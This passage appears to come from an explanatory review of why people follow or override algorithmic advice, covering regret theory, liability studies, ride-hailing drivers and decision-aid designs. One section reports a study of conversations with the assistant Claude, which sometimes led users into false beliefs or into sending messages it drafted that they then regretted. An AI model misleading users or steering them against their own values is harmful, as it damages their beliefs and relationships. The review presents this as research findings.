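McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, feeling a loss more strongly than an equal gain, can have the same effect as a penalty from a court or a manager if people measure gains and losses from what would have happened had they followed the advice. A doctor who feels losses twice as strongly as gains sends a patient home only if his risk is below about 5% when the system recommends a scan, but below 18% when it recommends sending him home. She therefore follows the system too much in both cases. A fear of lawsuits would mostly push her towards scanning, since few patients sue over a needless scan.

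Experiments with mock jurors suggest that radiologists face a greater legal risk when they miss something an AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

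These figures imply a smaller penalty than the one in the example. If the 9 units consisted entirely of the expected cost of losing a lawsuit, an increase from 56% to 75% would raise them to about 12, and the threshold would fall from 10% to 7.7% instead of 5%. But radiologists may respond to what they fear jurors will do, and the study did not measure radiologists' decisions.

The penalty also depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI had always flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks that radiologists have strong incentives not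 to disagree with AI, and that patients face unnecessary tests and worry as a result.

Following the recommendation more often is harmful in this model because the doctor starts out with the right priorities and interprets the recommendation correctly. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that a penalty for ignoring the system might improve her decisions if she began by sending too many people home. The hiring managers who made too many exceptions to the job test might also have done better if they had faced a similar penalty.

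### Where the other outcome becomes visible

How much people can learn from their overrides depends on what they later see of the option they rejected:

| Decision | What the person can see of the rejected option |
|---|---|
| Which share to buy | Its price, which the market publishes |
| Whether to buy a ticket now or wait | Later fares, if she keeps looking |
| How much stock to order | What a larger order would have sold, unless she sells out |
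| Whether to take a biopsy | The truth if she takes one; otherwise perhaps later symptoms |
| Whether to hire an applicant | His performance if she hires him; otherwise nothing |
| Which route to drive | Usually only an estimate |
| Which of two treatments to give | Nothing for that patient |

Users can most easily learn whether they beat the machine with shares and tickets, because a small buyer's choice barely affects the price of the alternative. A traveller whose app advises her to wait may buy a ticket for £120 anyway and see the same flight for £95 a week later. She then knows that her override cost her £25, provided she would otherwise have bought the ticket then.

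A user who sees exactly how much each override gained or lost can still take a long time to learn whether she is good at overriding. Suppose an algorithm's portfolio earns an average of 2 percentage points a year more than an investor's own, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average difference would take (2 × 10 / 2)² = 100 years to reach twice its standard error.

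When people override a recommended stock order, what they learn about demand depends on whether they order more or less than recommended. A baker who makes 110 loaves when the software recommends 140 may sell out and feel vindicated, but she can't tell whether she turned away 5 customers or 30. If she makes more than the software recommends, the leftovers show her how far she overshot. A shop that habitually orders too little may therefore get less evidence of its mistake than one that orders too much.

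Hiring and bail are similarly one-sided, and here the two models interact. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a manager who rejects a good applicant, or a judge who jails a harmless defendant, may escape criticism because nobody sees what that person would have done. Fear of blame pushes both towards the choice that prevents them from learning whether they were right. The same fear helps the doctor deciding on a scan to learn, because each scan she orders out of caution shows whether the patient had a bleed.

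A driver who ignores a recommended route doesn't find out how long it would have taken, but the navigation company could often tell her, because other people drove it the same evening. When a doctor overrides a recommended treatment, nobody knows how that patient would have done on it. A trial can show which treatment works better on average, but not whether the doctor was right to depart from the recommendation for one unusual patient.

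## Regret and satisfaction after following or overriding

A traveller who buys a plane ticket against her app's advice and then sees the fare drop has lost money and may also be annoyed with herself. Expecting that annoyance can change her decision before she buys.

### Regret theory

In 1982 David Bell, and independently Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed that people choosing under uncertainty care about how their outcome compares with what another choice would have brought them, as well as about the outcome itself. In its simplest form, an outcome worth x, when the rejected option would have been worth y, has a total value of

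x + R(x − y)

R is zero if the two outcomes are equal. It is negative if the rejected option would have been better, which is regret, and can be positive if the rejected option would have been worse, which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing. To compare two options, a person calculates this total for every way events could go, weights each by its probability, and chooses the option with the higher average.

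Suppose a ticket costs £120 today and the app advises waiting. The fare has a 70% chance of falling by £20 and a 30% chance of rising by £40, so people who wait pay £118 on average. Suppose also that the traveller feels no rejoicing, but that ending up d pounds worse off than she could have been feels like losing another d²/50 pounds. A £20 mistake then feels like an extra loss of £8, and a £40 mistake like an extra loss of £32. Her average costs, including regret, are:

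follow the app and wait: 118 + 0.3 × 32 = £127.60

override it and buy now: 120 + 0.7 × 8 = £125.60

She overrides the app, although this costs her £2 more on average, because she wants to avoid a smaller chance of a much larger regret. Her choice depends on regret growing faster than the size of the mistake. If each pound of avoidable loss felt like losing an extra 50p, waiting would cost £124 and buying £127, including regret, so she would follow the app. With only two options, regret proportional to the loss never changes the choice.

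Her choice also depends on what she will see afterwards. If she stops checking fares once she has bought a ticket, she never finds out whether the price fell, so only waiting can lead to regret. Buying now then costs her £120 in total, while waiting costs £127.60. Overriding can therefore be more attractive when people won't see how the rejected option turned out, even though this also makes it hard to learn from the override.

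Someone who pays £2 to avoid a bad feeling is acting on a preference, like someone who pays a little more for a quieter hotel room. But she is making a mistake if she overestimates how bad she would feel.

Disappointment comes from comparing what happened with something better that could have happened, whether or not the person had a choice. If the traveller waits and the fare rises, she can be disappointed that it rose and also regret having waited. If her employer's travel office made the decision, she can still be disappointed, but she has no decision of her own to regret.

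### Bad outcomes after advice from an AI or an expert

People usually feel regret when they hold themselves responsible for a bad outcome, and disappointment when they blame outside events. Someone who follows bad advice might therefore feel disappointed, while someone who rejects good advice might feel regret. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska tested how these feelings depend on who gave the advice and whether the person followed it.

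The researchers recruited 366 people through social media and analysed answers from 212, after excluding those who did not finish, took too little or too much time, or failed a check in the regret questionnaire. The 212 were 27 years old on average, and 72% were women. Each participant imagined three decisions, about a flight, a winter jacket and an investment in shares. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read that the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human expert, and that they had followed or rejected it.

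Every story ended badly. Participants who followed the advice to wait for a cheaper flight read that the fare had risen from 542 to 778 złoty. Those who rejected it and bought at 778 read that the fare had then fallen to 542. After each story, participants rated their feelings and their willingness to take the same adviser's advice again, from 1 to 5:

| Adviser and decision | Regret | Disappointment | Willingness to use the adviser again |
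|---|---|---|---|
| AI, followed | 4.10 | 3.47 | 1.86 |
| AI, rejected | 3.93 | 3.54 | 3.56 |
| Expert, followed | 3.96 | 3.71 | 2.04 |
| Expert, rejected | 4.07 | 3.28 | 3.95 |

Average regret was the same for AI advice as for expert advice, and almost the same whether people followed or rejected the advice. People may have regretted following an AI slightly more than following an expert, and rejecting an expert slightly more than rejecting an AI. But this pattern barely reached statistical significance, and neither difference was significant on its own.

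The results differed among the three stories. People who rejected good advice about shares reported more regret than those who followed bad advice (4.33 against 4.02), but people who rejected good advice about a jacket reported less (3.69 against 3.94). The investor lost 35%, missed a 25% gain and failed to save a deposit for a home, whereas the jacket buyer only missed a somewhat larger discount. Perhaps people regret ignoring good advice more when the stakes are high. But there was only one story about each kind of decision, so some other detail of the stories could also explain the difference.

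Disappointment differed more clearly. People were more disappointed after following an expert's bad advice than after rejecting an expert's good advice, but with AI advice they were about equally disappointed in both cases. Stachowicz and Idzikowska had expected bad AI advice to disappoint people more than bad expert advice, because people think of algorithms as precise. Bad expert advice disappointed them more instead, though the difference could be due to chance.

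### Why rejecting advice seemed to preserve trust

By far the largest difference was in willingness to use the adviser again, which averaged 3.75 among people who had rejected the advice and 1.95 among those who had followed it. But rejected advice had always been right and followed advice had always been wrong. People have good reason to return to an adviser they have just learned was right, so the adviser's accuracy, rather than the choice to follow or reject it, could explain the whole gap.

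Stachowicz and Idzikowska recommend that later studies separately vary whether people override the advice and whether the advice is right. Such studies would have to include good outcomes. When there are only two options, such as buying now or waiting, people who follow good advice or reject bad advice end up with the better one. An experiment in which everyone regrets the outcome leaves out these cases, so it can't separate the effect of overriding from the effect of the adviser having been right.

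Participants were also more willing to return to the expert (3.00) than to the AI (2.71), which looks like a general preference for human advice. Among people who had followed bad advice, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the study does not support the idea that people punish a machine's error more harshly than a person's.

The measures of emotion were weak. The regret score averaged two answers, one about wishing the choice had been different and the other about feeling responsible. If both measure the same feeling, people who agree strongly with one should usually agree strongly with the other. Researchers measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha and often look for at least 0.7. Here it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the regret and disappointment scores, which for two questions implies a correlation of only about 0.15 to 0.34.

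This may have happened because people can feel one part of regret without the other. A traveller may wish she had bought earlier but still hold the app responsible. In any case, noisy scores make real differences harder to detect, so the equal averages for AI and expert advice are only weak evidence that the source doesn't matter.

### Two studies that found more regret with AI

*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) measured regret with five questions that were much more consistent, with an alpha of 0.89. The 245 participants, all UK residents, imagined being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. They could ask a senior analyst for help or use an AI tool such as ChatGPT. Participants read what their boss or colleagues usually did and which option they themselves had chosen. They then read that the client had complained about the report.

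The table combines the groups who observed a boss with those who observed colleagues, since this made no clear difference. It shows average regret from 1 to 5:

| Participant's choice | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |
| Used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |

Using AI led to more regret than asking the analyst, whatever other people did, but the gap was smaller when AI was the normal choice. After adjusting for age, sex and education, Kornowicz and colleagues estimate that using AI added 0.89 points of regret and going against the norm added 0.25. The table suggests that going against the norm added regret almost only for people who used AI when others asked the analyst.

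Blame may explain this. In their written answers, some participants who had gone against the norm by going to the analyst blamed the analyst for the result. Participants blamed technology less than they blamed people, so they kept more of the responsibility themselves. Albright suggested that a recommendation protected Kentucky judges from blame. If the participants' answers are typical, a human adviser may protect people from blame better than an AI does.

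The other study, *Guidance Source Matters* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025), gave 87 people a real task. They chose 5 to 15 of the 33 columns in a customer dataset for a report on what drives a company's sales. Four of the five groups could ask for up to ten suggestions, seven relevant and three irrelevant. Depending on the group, the software attributed the suggestions to an AI, a respected expert, a group of analysts in the participant's organisation, or nobody in particular. The fifth group got no suggestions.

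Participants rated how much they regretted relying on the guidance, from 1 to 7. The median was 5 for the AI, 2 for both the expert and the group of analysts, and 3.5 for guidance with no named source. Yet participants rated the AI's guidance as adding more value than the expert's or the group's.

Each group had only 17 or 18 members, and four people in each of the four groups with guidance never requested a suggestion, so nearly a quarter of those asked about their regret had no guidance to regret. People in the AI group also tended to request more suggestions (a median of five, against three for the expert and the group of analysts), so they may have felt more regret because they relied on the guidance more. In a regression that accounted for participants' opinions of the guidance, the AI label added about 1.5 points to regret compared with the group of analysts. When the regression instead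 used how much those opinions changed during the task, the label added about 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

### What people were regretting

The three studies asked about regret in different situations:

| Study | Decision that people might regret | What they learned about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Stachowicz and Idzikowska | Buying now or waiting, after advice from one source | The other option would have been better |
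| Kornowicz and colleagues | Asking an AI or asking a person | The client disliked the report |
| Narechania and colleagues | Relying on suggestions from one source | Nothing |

In the consulting story, the obvious alternative to using AI was asking an experienced colleague. It is easy to imagine the colleague doing better, and nothing in the story contradicts this. In the flight story, the alternative was buying at another time, and the ticket price at that time was the same whether the advice had come from an AI or an expert. People may therefore regret choosing an AI over an available human, but feel no worse about an AI's bad advice than about an expert's when they had nobody else to ask.

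This explanation fits all of the results except, perhaps, those of the data-analysis study, where participants had one source of guidance and no human to turn to. Those participants did not learn how their choices turned out, so they could not compare outcomes. Their answers may express unease about having used an AI for work that, according to their instructions, a boss would examine. Something similar may have troubled Almog's participants, who rejected good AI advice when they expected someone to review how often they had used it.

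In a direct test, researchers would give everyone the same story about a flight or a report and randomly vary whether participants could have asked a person instead of the AI. Until someone runs that test, differences in the questions, tasks and participants could also explain the conflicting results. Of the three studies, only Stachowicz and Idzikowska's compares regret after following advice with regret after rejecting it.

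### Regret in conversations with Claude

Imagined regret may differ from what people feel after a real decision. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of real regret in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers studied whether the assistant sometimes leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that conflict with their own values. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. One model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A second rated the rest for the risk of these harms and, if the risk was moderate or severe, also looked for evidence that the harm had occurred. For actions, the evidence included users saying that they regretted listening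 to the assistant or resented having ignored their own instincts.

The model found such evidence about actions in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly one in 5,600. Typically, users had followed Claude's advice and sent a romantic interest, former partner or relative a message that it had drafted or coached them through. Many then said they regretted it at once, that the message did not sound like them, or that they should have trusted their intuition. The published phrases illustrate what users said and are not exact quotations.

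The 0.018% is a share of all conversations, including the many in which nobody asked for personal advice, so it doesn't measure how often people regret taking Claude's advice. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many conversations include a user acting on such advice and then reporting back, which nobody knows. If only one in 100 did, the same number of cases would be 1.8% of those conversations.

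The count also misses most ways of regretting advice. Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they missed users who regretted a message the next day and never mentioned it, or mentioned it in a new conversation. For this reason, they describe their estimates as a likely lower bound on harm. They also did not look for users who rejected good advice and later wished they had followed it, so the data can't show whether following or overriding leads to more regret.

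Users can also feel no regret in the most harmful cases. The model flagged evidence in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship because of an imagined conspiracy. Most of these users kept their false beliefs and expressed no regret. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of harm had a higher share of positive ratings than average. A user's satisfaction at the end of a conversation is therefore poor evidence that she was right to follow the assistant.

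### How drivers win against an app

Some of the richest evidence on satisfaction comes from people who deal with an algorithm all day. Cameron conducted 136 interviews with 63 ride-hailing drivers in 23 North American cities, and also drove for a ride-hailing company herself. She found that drivers made the work engaging by turning it into one of two games.

Drivers playing what she calls the relational game try to give passengers a good ride. They offer water and phone chargers, console people who are upset, or decorate the car. They keep score with the app's ratings and compliments, which some check even when they are not working. These drivers did not report earning more in tips, and raising a rating from 4.8 to 4.9 brought them no concrete benefit. They mostly followed the app's suggestions about where to drive and which rides to take, believed it was on their side, and felt they were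 winning.

In the efficiency game, drivers try to earn as much as possible in as little time as possible. They avoid conversation and unpaid stops, and they often override the app. Drivers who played this game generally felt that they were losing. Some ignored the app's alerts about surges (areas where high demand had raised fares) because the higher fares tended to vanish before the drivers arrived. Others refused passengers who were more than ten minutes away. Many kept their own spreadsheets or ledgers because they did not trust the app to count their earnings correctly.

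The drivers who overrode the app most were not happier than the others. Cameron's explanation is that they could never be sure they had beaten it. A five-star rating confirms a good ride, but a driver who declines a fare can't see what she would have earned by accepting it. Pay may matter as much as this uncertainty. A driver who thinks the pay is unfair has reasons both to resist the app and to dislike the job, so overriding may not have caused the unhappiness.

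The two groups also overlapped. Cameron writes that most drivers mainly played one game, but she quotes some as examples of both. One driver accepted 98% to 99% of rides and loved his compliments from passengers, yet drove away from surge areas. Another, who called himself the company's partner, became bitter after the company suspended him over a doubtful complaint, and he quit soon after it reinstated him.

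Drivers on an online forum sounded much more pleased about getting around the app. Vasudevan and Chan (2022), in *Gamification and work games*, analysed 157 discussions among Uber drivers from 2018 to 2020, after the company had redesigned its app around challenges, points and status levels. They distinguish "grinding", or working through these challenges for the rewards, from "oppositional play", or using the app's features in ways the company did not intend.

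In one oppositional game, "longhauling", drivers override the recommended route and look for one that covers more miles but takes no longer. The passenger has already agreed a fixed price, so the driver's extra pay for the distance comes out of Uber's share. Drivers posted pictures of their earnings, sometimes circling the negative amount that Uber had made on the trip. One called it a "double win", because he had gained and Uber had lost.

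In another game, drivers entered a surge area to collect a fixed bonus and then used it on a trip in a neighbouring town. In a third, they hid from passengers for five minutes to collect a $5 fee for a missed pickup. The forum's members argued about whether hiding was fair. Drivers can enjoy beating the algorithm even when it harms someone else, as hiding clearly harmed the passengers.

The forum and the interviews may differ because drivers can see what they earn from longhauling. The app shows the driver's pay and Uber's share for each trip, so a driver can see that the longer route paid more, at least before fuel. Cameron's efficiency players had no such figure for a ride they had declined. But people also go to a forum to boast, and Vasudevan and Chan chose discussions with at least 50 comments, which may have favoured strong opinions. They did not measure how satisfied drivers were or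 how many played these games.

### Measuring the pleasure of beating a recommendation

None of these studies directly measures the pleasure of beating a recommendation. The interviews and forum posts record how people feel about a job, so their feelings about beating the app are hard to separate from their feelings about pay, passengers and freedom. Experiments in which people adjust an algorithm's forecast have measured satisfaction with the process, not enjoyment of beating the algorithm.

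Regret theory suggests a way to measure the added pleasure of beating an algorithm. Suppose two travellers each pay £100 for a flight that would have cost £140 if they had chosen differently. One followed her app and the other overrode it. The theory predicts that they will be equally satisfied, because satisfaction depends only on what they got and what they would have got otherwise. If the one who overrode is happier, the difference is the added pleasure. An experimenter could create such pairs by randomly varying which option the app recommends, while keeping the prices the same and showing both travellers what the other option would have cost.

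The same experiment could test whether losing to the machine hurts more than an ordinary mistake. If the pain of losing to it is stronger than the pleasure of beating it, people may override less than they would if they cared only about money. If the pleasure is stronger, they may keep overriding even when they know they lose on average, just as some people keep gambling.

### Can satisfaction keep people in poor work?

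Some researchers see the pleasure of these games as part of the problem. The idea goes back to the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who described in 1979 how factory workers paid by the piece made a game of beating their production targets. The game gave them pride and relief from boredom, and it also got them to work hard on terms the owners had set. Vasudevan and Chan reach a similar conclusion about Uber. Grinders and oppositional players both keep driving under rules the company can change, and the company can remove them from the platform if they go too far.

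Cameron (2024) finds in *The Making of the Good Bad Job* that following an app's suggestions and manipulating it both make workers feel skilful and lead them to take part enthusiastically, even though the two behaviours are nearly opposite. She argues that this feeling of choice can hide deeper problems with the work. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's publication, she gave deciding whether to follow the GPS as an example of a small but real choice. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, the company also benefits. Drivers who switch the app off and on or decline several rides in a row to push up prices may feel in control, and they also stay at work, which is one of the firm's main aims.

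On this view, an override can benefit a driver on a single trip and still help keep her in a job that is bad for her. A driver who gains $4 by taking a longer route may feel clever enough to overlook a cut in her basic rate that costs her $20 a day. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) describes a related gap between the self-empowerment that platforms promise and what many of their workers experience.

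Despite this satisfaction, most drivers leave within six months, and yearly turnover is 40% to 70%, according to estimates that Cameron cites. The games could still make drivers stay longer, but none of these studies compares how long similar drivers stay with and without the games. The unhappy efficiency players also kept driving for a time. A simpler reason to stay is that most drivers in the study relied on the money for essentials such as household bills.

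Some drivers also had good reasons to be satisfied. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Cameron began her research believing gig work was exploitative, but that many drivers told her they really liked it. One woman with several autoimmune diseases had not had steady work for more than 15 years. In her first year of driving, she got a credit card, a car and then her own apartment. An immigrant who had worked nights at a petrol station earned more by driving and was helping put two children through college. Their satisfaction reflected what they knew about their other options, not only the app's influence on them.

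Judging whether the work is poor therefore requires looking at things like pay after costs, safety and each driver's alternatives. A driver's enjoyment of beating the app is weak evidence about any of these.

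## Tests of designs that match trust to performance

Whether a design improves decisions depends on which overrides it stops, though designers often count it as a success when people simply follow the system more. Take again the machine that gets 80 of 100 questions right and the user who overrides 20 of its answers, correcting 8 wrong ones and spoiling 12 right ones, for a total of 76. If a new screen leads her to drop half of those overrides at random, she corrects 4, spoils 6 and gets 78 right. If the screen instead helps her recognise 8 of the answers she would have spoiled, she still corrects 8, spoils only 4 and gets 84 right. She follows the machine more in both cases, but she gains 8 correct answers when the screen helps her tell good answers from bad ones, and only 2 when it doesn't.

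### Adjustable forecasts

In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, people had to accept or reject a model's forecasts as a whole. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether more people would accept a model if they could change its forecasts a little.

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test. They saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used, and they learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three groups then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for the whole round, and each group had different rules about changing the model's forecasts. The second experiment repeated the task online with 816 people and tighter limits on those changes.

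| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% |
| First | All 20, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| First | Any 10 of the 20, by any amount | 73% |
| Second | None | 47% |
| Second | All 20, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | All 20, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | All 20, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Cutting the limit on changes to the model's forecasts from 10 percentiles to 2 made no clear difference to how many people accepted the model. People with a limit of 10 changed the forecasts by 5 percentiles on average, and those with a limit of 2 changed them by 1.3. In both experiments, the groups that could make changes had smaller errors and earned more than the group that could not, mainly because fewer of them relied on their own forecasts.

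A fourth group in the first experiment received the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. Their forecasts ended up 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with almost 19 for people who forecast without seeing the model's. Showing people the model's forecast first may therefore account for much of the shift toward it, even without any rule about how far they can depart from it.

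The third experiment, with 818 people online, tested whether people still accept a model after using it. For a first round of ten forecasts, the researchers randomly assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, and the limit made little difference to their satisfaction. But those who could adjust freely made larger errors than those who had to use the forecasts unchanged. The limited group's errors fell in between and did not clearly differ from either group's.

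Everyone then learned their average error and chose a method for a second round. Of the people who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. Adjusting the model may have taught people to respect it, but those who couldn't adjust it had also made no forecasts of their own, so they had no feedback on how poor their own judgement was.

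In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who adjusted within the limit, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who forecast alone. People chose their own methods, so the gaps partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better. The difference between 17.9 and 18.2 could be due to chance. Limited adjustment therefore seems to help by keeping people close to a good model, with little sign that the adjustments themselves improve accuracy.

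### Whether two percentiles count as control

A limit of 2 percentiles gives people almost no influence on the result. Moving every forecast by the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would cut the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles. The bonus in the second experiment fell by 10 cents for every 5 percentiles of error, so it would have been 20 cents either way. One could object that such a design gains people's consent by giving them token control, like the news-feed controls that did nothing but left users more satisfied.

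The participants had to type out a sentence describing the limit before they chose, so they knew about it. They also made more money. If some people like to influence the result, a small adjustment is enough to satisfy that wish, which also applies to forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment, allowing participants to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who accepted another participant's from 21% to 41%.

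The objection is much stronger when the user knows something the algorithm doesn't. If the baker needs to add 60 loaves for a street festival but can adjust the forecast by only 10, she will bake 50 too few, and her manager might blame her for a forecast that she approved but could not correct. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not improve accuracy when forecasters have important information of this kind.

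The rule that let people change half of the forecasts by any amount suits the baker better, because she can leave ordinary days alone and make one large correction. Participants accepted that rule almost as readily as the 10-percentile limit. Zalando also restricted overrides without capping their size, by blocking those it forecast to be the worst. But neither a cap nor a quota helps the baker notice which forecasts need changing. The experiments also used only a model that was better than the participants, so they don't show whether people would accept a bad model just as readily if they had a little control over its forecasts.

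### Warnings and endorsements

A program that learned from past data may go wrong on a case unlike anything in that data. Suppose a café's software has learned from days between 5 and 30 degrees, and tomorrow will be 38. The manager should probably adjust tomorrow's forecast for cold drinks a lot, and an ordinary day's forecast very little.

*Warnings and Endorsements* reports three experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues that tested whether people make this distinction. Three of the four researchers had found that people average their own forecast with an algorithm's whether or not they know something extra. They expected a similar habit here, in which people adjust usual and unusual cases by amounts that are too similar. If the café's forecast needs no change on ordinary days and 40 extra drinks on the hot day, a manager who adds 20 every day is wrong by 20 each time.

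In the first experiment, people who faced a mix of usual and unusual cases made predictions further from the best possible one than people who faced only one kind. The distance was 143% greater in one comparison and 176% in the other. People who saw only unusual cases could settle on one large adjustment, so the difficulty was in switching between large and small adjustments.

The second experiment added a warning to cases that lay outside the data the program had learned from, and an endorsement to usual cases. The warning alone reduced people's distance from the best prediction by 35%, the endorsement alone by 28%, and both together by 49%. If these figures carry over to the first experiment, people with both signals would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who faced only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the signals also worked when some cases lay only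 just outside the range of the data, where the line between usual and unusual is least clear.

This is better evidence than a rise in acceptance, by the standard of the 100-question example, because the signals changed how much people adjusted in the right cases. The endorsement matters as much as the warning for someone who overrides too often, because it shows which forecasts to leave alone.

The signals flag unusual data, but a prediction can be wrong even when the data look normal. If the police are about to close a lane, a navigation app's data may still look normal, and an endorsement would then discourage the one driver who has heard about the closure from overriding the app. Designers could reduce this risk by wording the endorsement narrowly, for instance as "similar to past evenings in our data" rather than "reliable".

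A general warning that an AI can make mistakes is easier to write than a warning about specific cases, because the designer doesn't need to know which cases are risky. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a general warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But users who get only this warning can't tell when the AI is wrong, so they may also reject more of its correct advice.

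### Systems that withhold advice

Designers can also have a system withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose that the machine with 80 right answers gets only 8 right among its 20 least certain cases, and 72 among the other 80. If it withholds those 20 answers and the user gets 12 of them right by herself, the total rises to 84, provided she follows the rest of the advice. Each extra override she makes at random among the remaining 80 lowers the total by 0.8 on average, so five would cancel the gain. The benefit therefore depends largely on how withholding some answers affects people's use of the advice they still get.

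Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed the checks. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were equally good. After answering, participants usually saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

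One group read that the AI would advise on every decision. The other read that it would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and in two of the middle four decisions this group saw the message "No advice available." In the last two decisions, both groups always received good advice that differed from their first answer. The researchers counted how often people switched to it, and compared the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill most highly with the rest:

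| Participants | Measure | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High self-rated skill | Switched to the advice | 38% | 53% |
| High self-rated skill | Mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Others | Switched to the advice | 73% | 68% |
| Others | Mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The fall from 73% to 68% could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups of users is statistically significant. The average effect, weighted by group size, is almost exactly zero, so reporting only that average would have suggested that withholding advice makes no difference. People's opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded, but the accuracy of their first answers did not.

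Among the confident users, withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased acceptance. When their first answer was wrong, those whose AI always advised switched 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes withheld advice switched 61% of the time early on and 67% later. These comparisons use only 182 answers, and the decline in the first group could be due to chance.

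Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired from constantly weighing advice against their own opinion, and that they get a rest when the AI stays silent. In their analysis, however, reduced burden accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose. People also reported the burden after making all their decisions, so those who had agreed with the AI may simply have remembered the task as easier.

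The larger limitation is that the AI withheld advice at random, and its advice was always good. This was a sensible way to isolate people's reaction to silence, but it ensured that any extra switches to the AI's advice were harmless or helpful. Confident users in the group with silences ended up with more right answers, relative to everyone else. With an AI that is sometimes wrong, greater acceptance could also mean accepting more of its errors, unless it withholds its mistaken advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggested withholding borderline recommendations for a different reason, so that people wouldn't fear being blamed for ignoring them.

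### Advice for people who follow only part of it

Designers can leave people's overrides as they are and change the recommendation to allow for them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who has a usual way of acting and follows advice only some of the time. If θ is the share of occasions on which she follows it, what she actually does is a mixture:

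actual behaviour = θ × recommended behaviour + (1 − θ) × usual behaviour

This makes little difference when each decision stands alone, but it can matter a lot when one decision affects the options for the next. Suppose a driver usually goes home through the villages, which takes 40 minutes. The ring road takes 35. The motorway takes 25 if she leaves it early and cuts through an industrial estate, but 60 if she stays on it, because of roadworks. Once on the motorway, she usually stays on. The best route is the motorway with the early exit.

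Now suppose she follows each instruction half of the time. If the app recommends the motorway, she takes the villages on half of her trips, the motorway with the early exit on a quarter, and the motorway with the roadworks on a quarter:

recommend the motorway: 0.5 × 40 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.25 × 60 = 41.25 minutes

recommend the ring road: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 35 = 37.5 minutes

It is better for the app to recommend the ring road, even though the motorway is the better route. Recommending the motorway would make her slower on average than having no app, because it leads her to a point where her old habit delays her most. The motorway becomes the better recommendation only if she follows more than about 71% of instructions.

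Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures can make the combination of person and algorithm arbitrarily worse than either alone. They also show that designers can efficiently compute the best advice for a given θ, and that this advice stays the same over a range of θ values and then switches, as it does at 71% here.

In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. Workers sometimes used a smaller box because the algorithm did not account for goods that fold or compress, and sometimes a larger one, perhaps to save effort. Researchers changed the recommendation for orders where the chance of an override was above 50%. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Part of this gain may have come from building knowledge that only the workers had into the algorithm.

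The basic model treats compliance as a fixed rate, unrelated to whether the advice is right. If a driver ignores the early exit only when she can see a lorry blocking it, her overrides are more useful than random ones. An app that steers her away from the motorway because she is "unreliable" loses that benefit. The model can let θ vary with the situation, but someone then has to estimate it. Drivers with different habits would also need different advice, and a driver who later discovered that her app had hidden the fastest route might trust it less.

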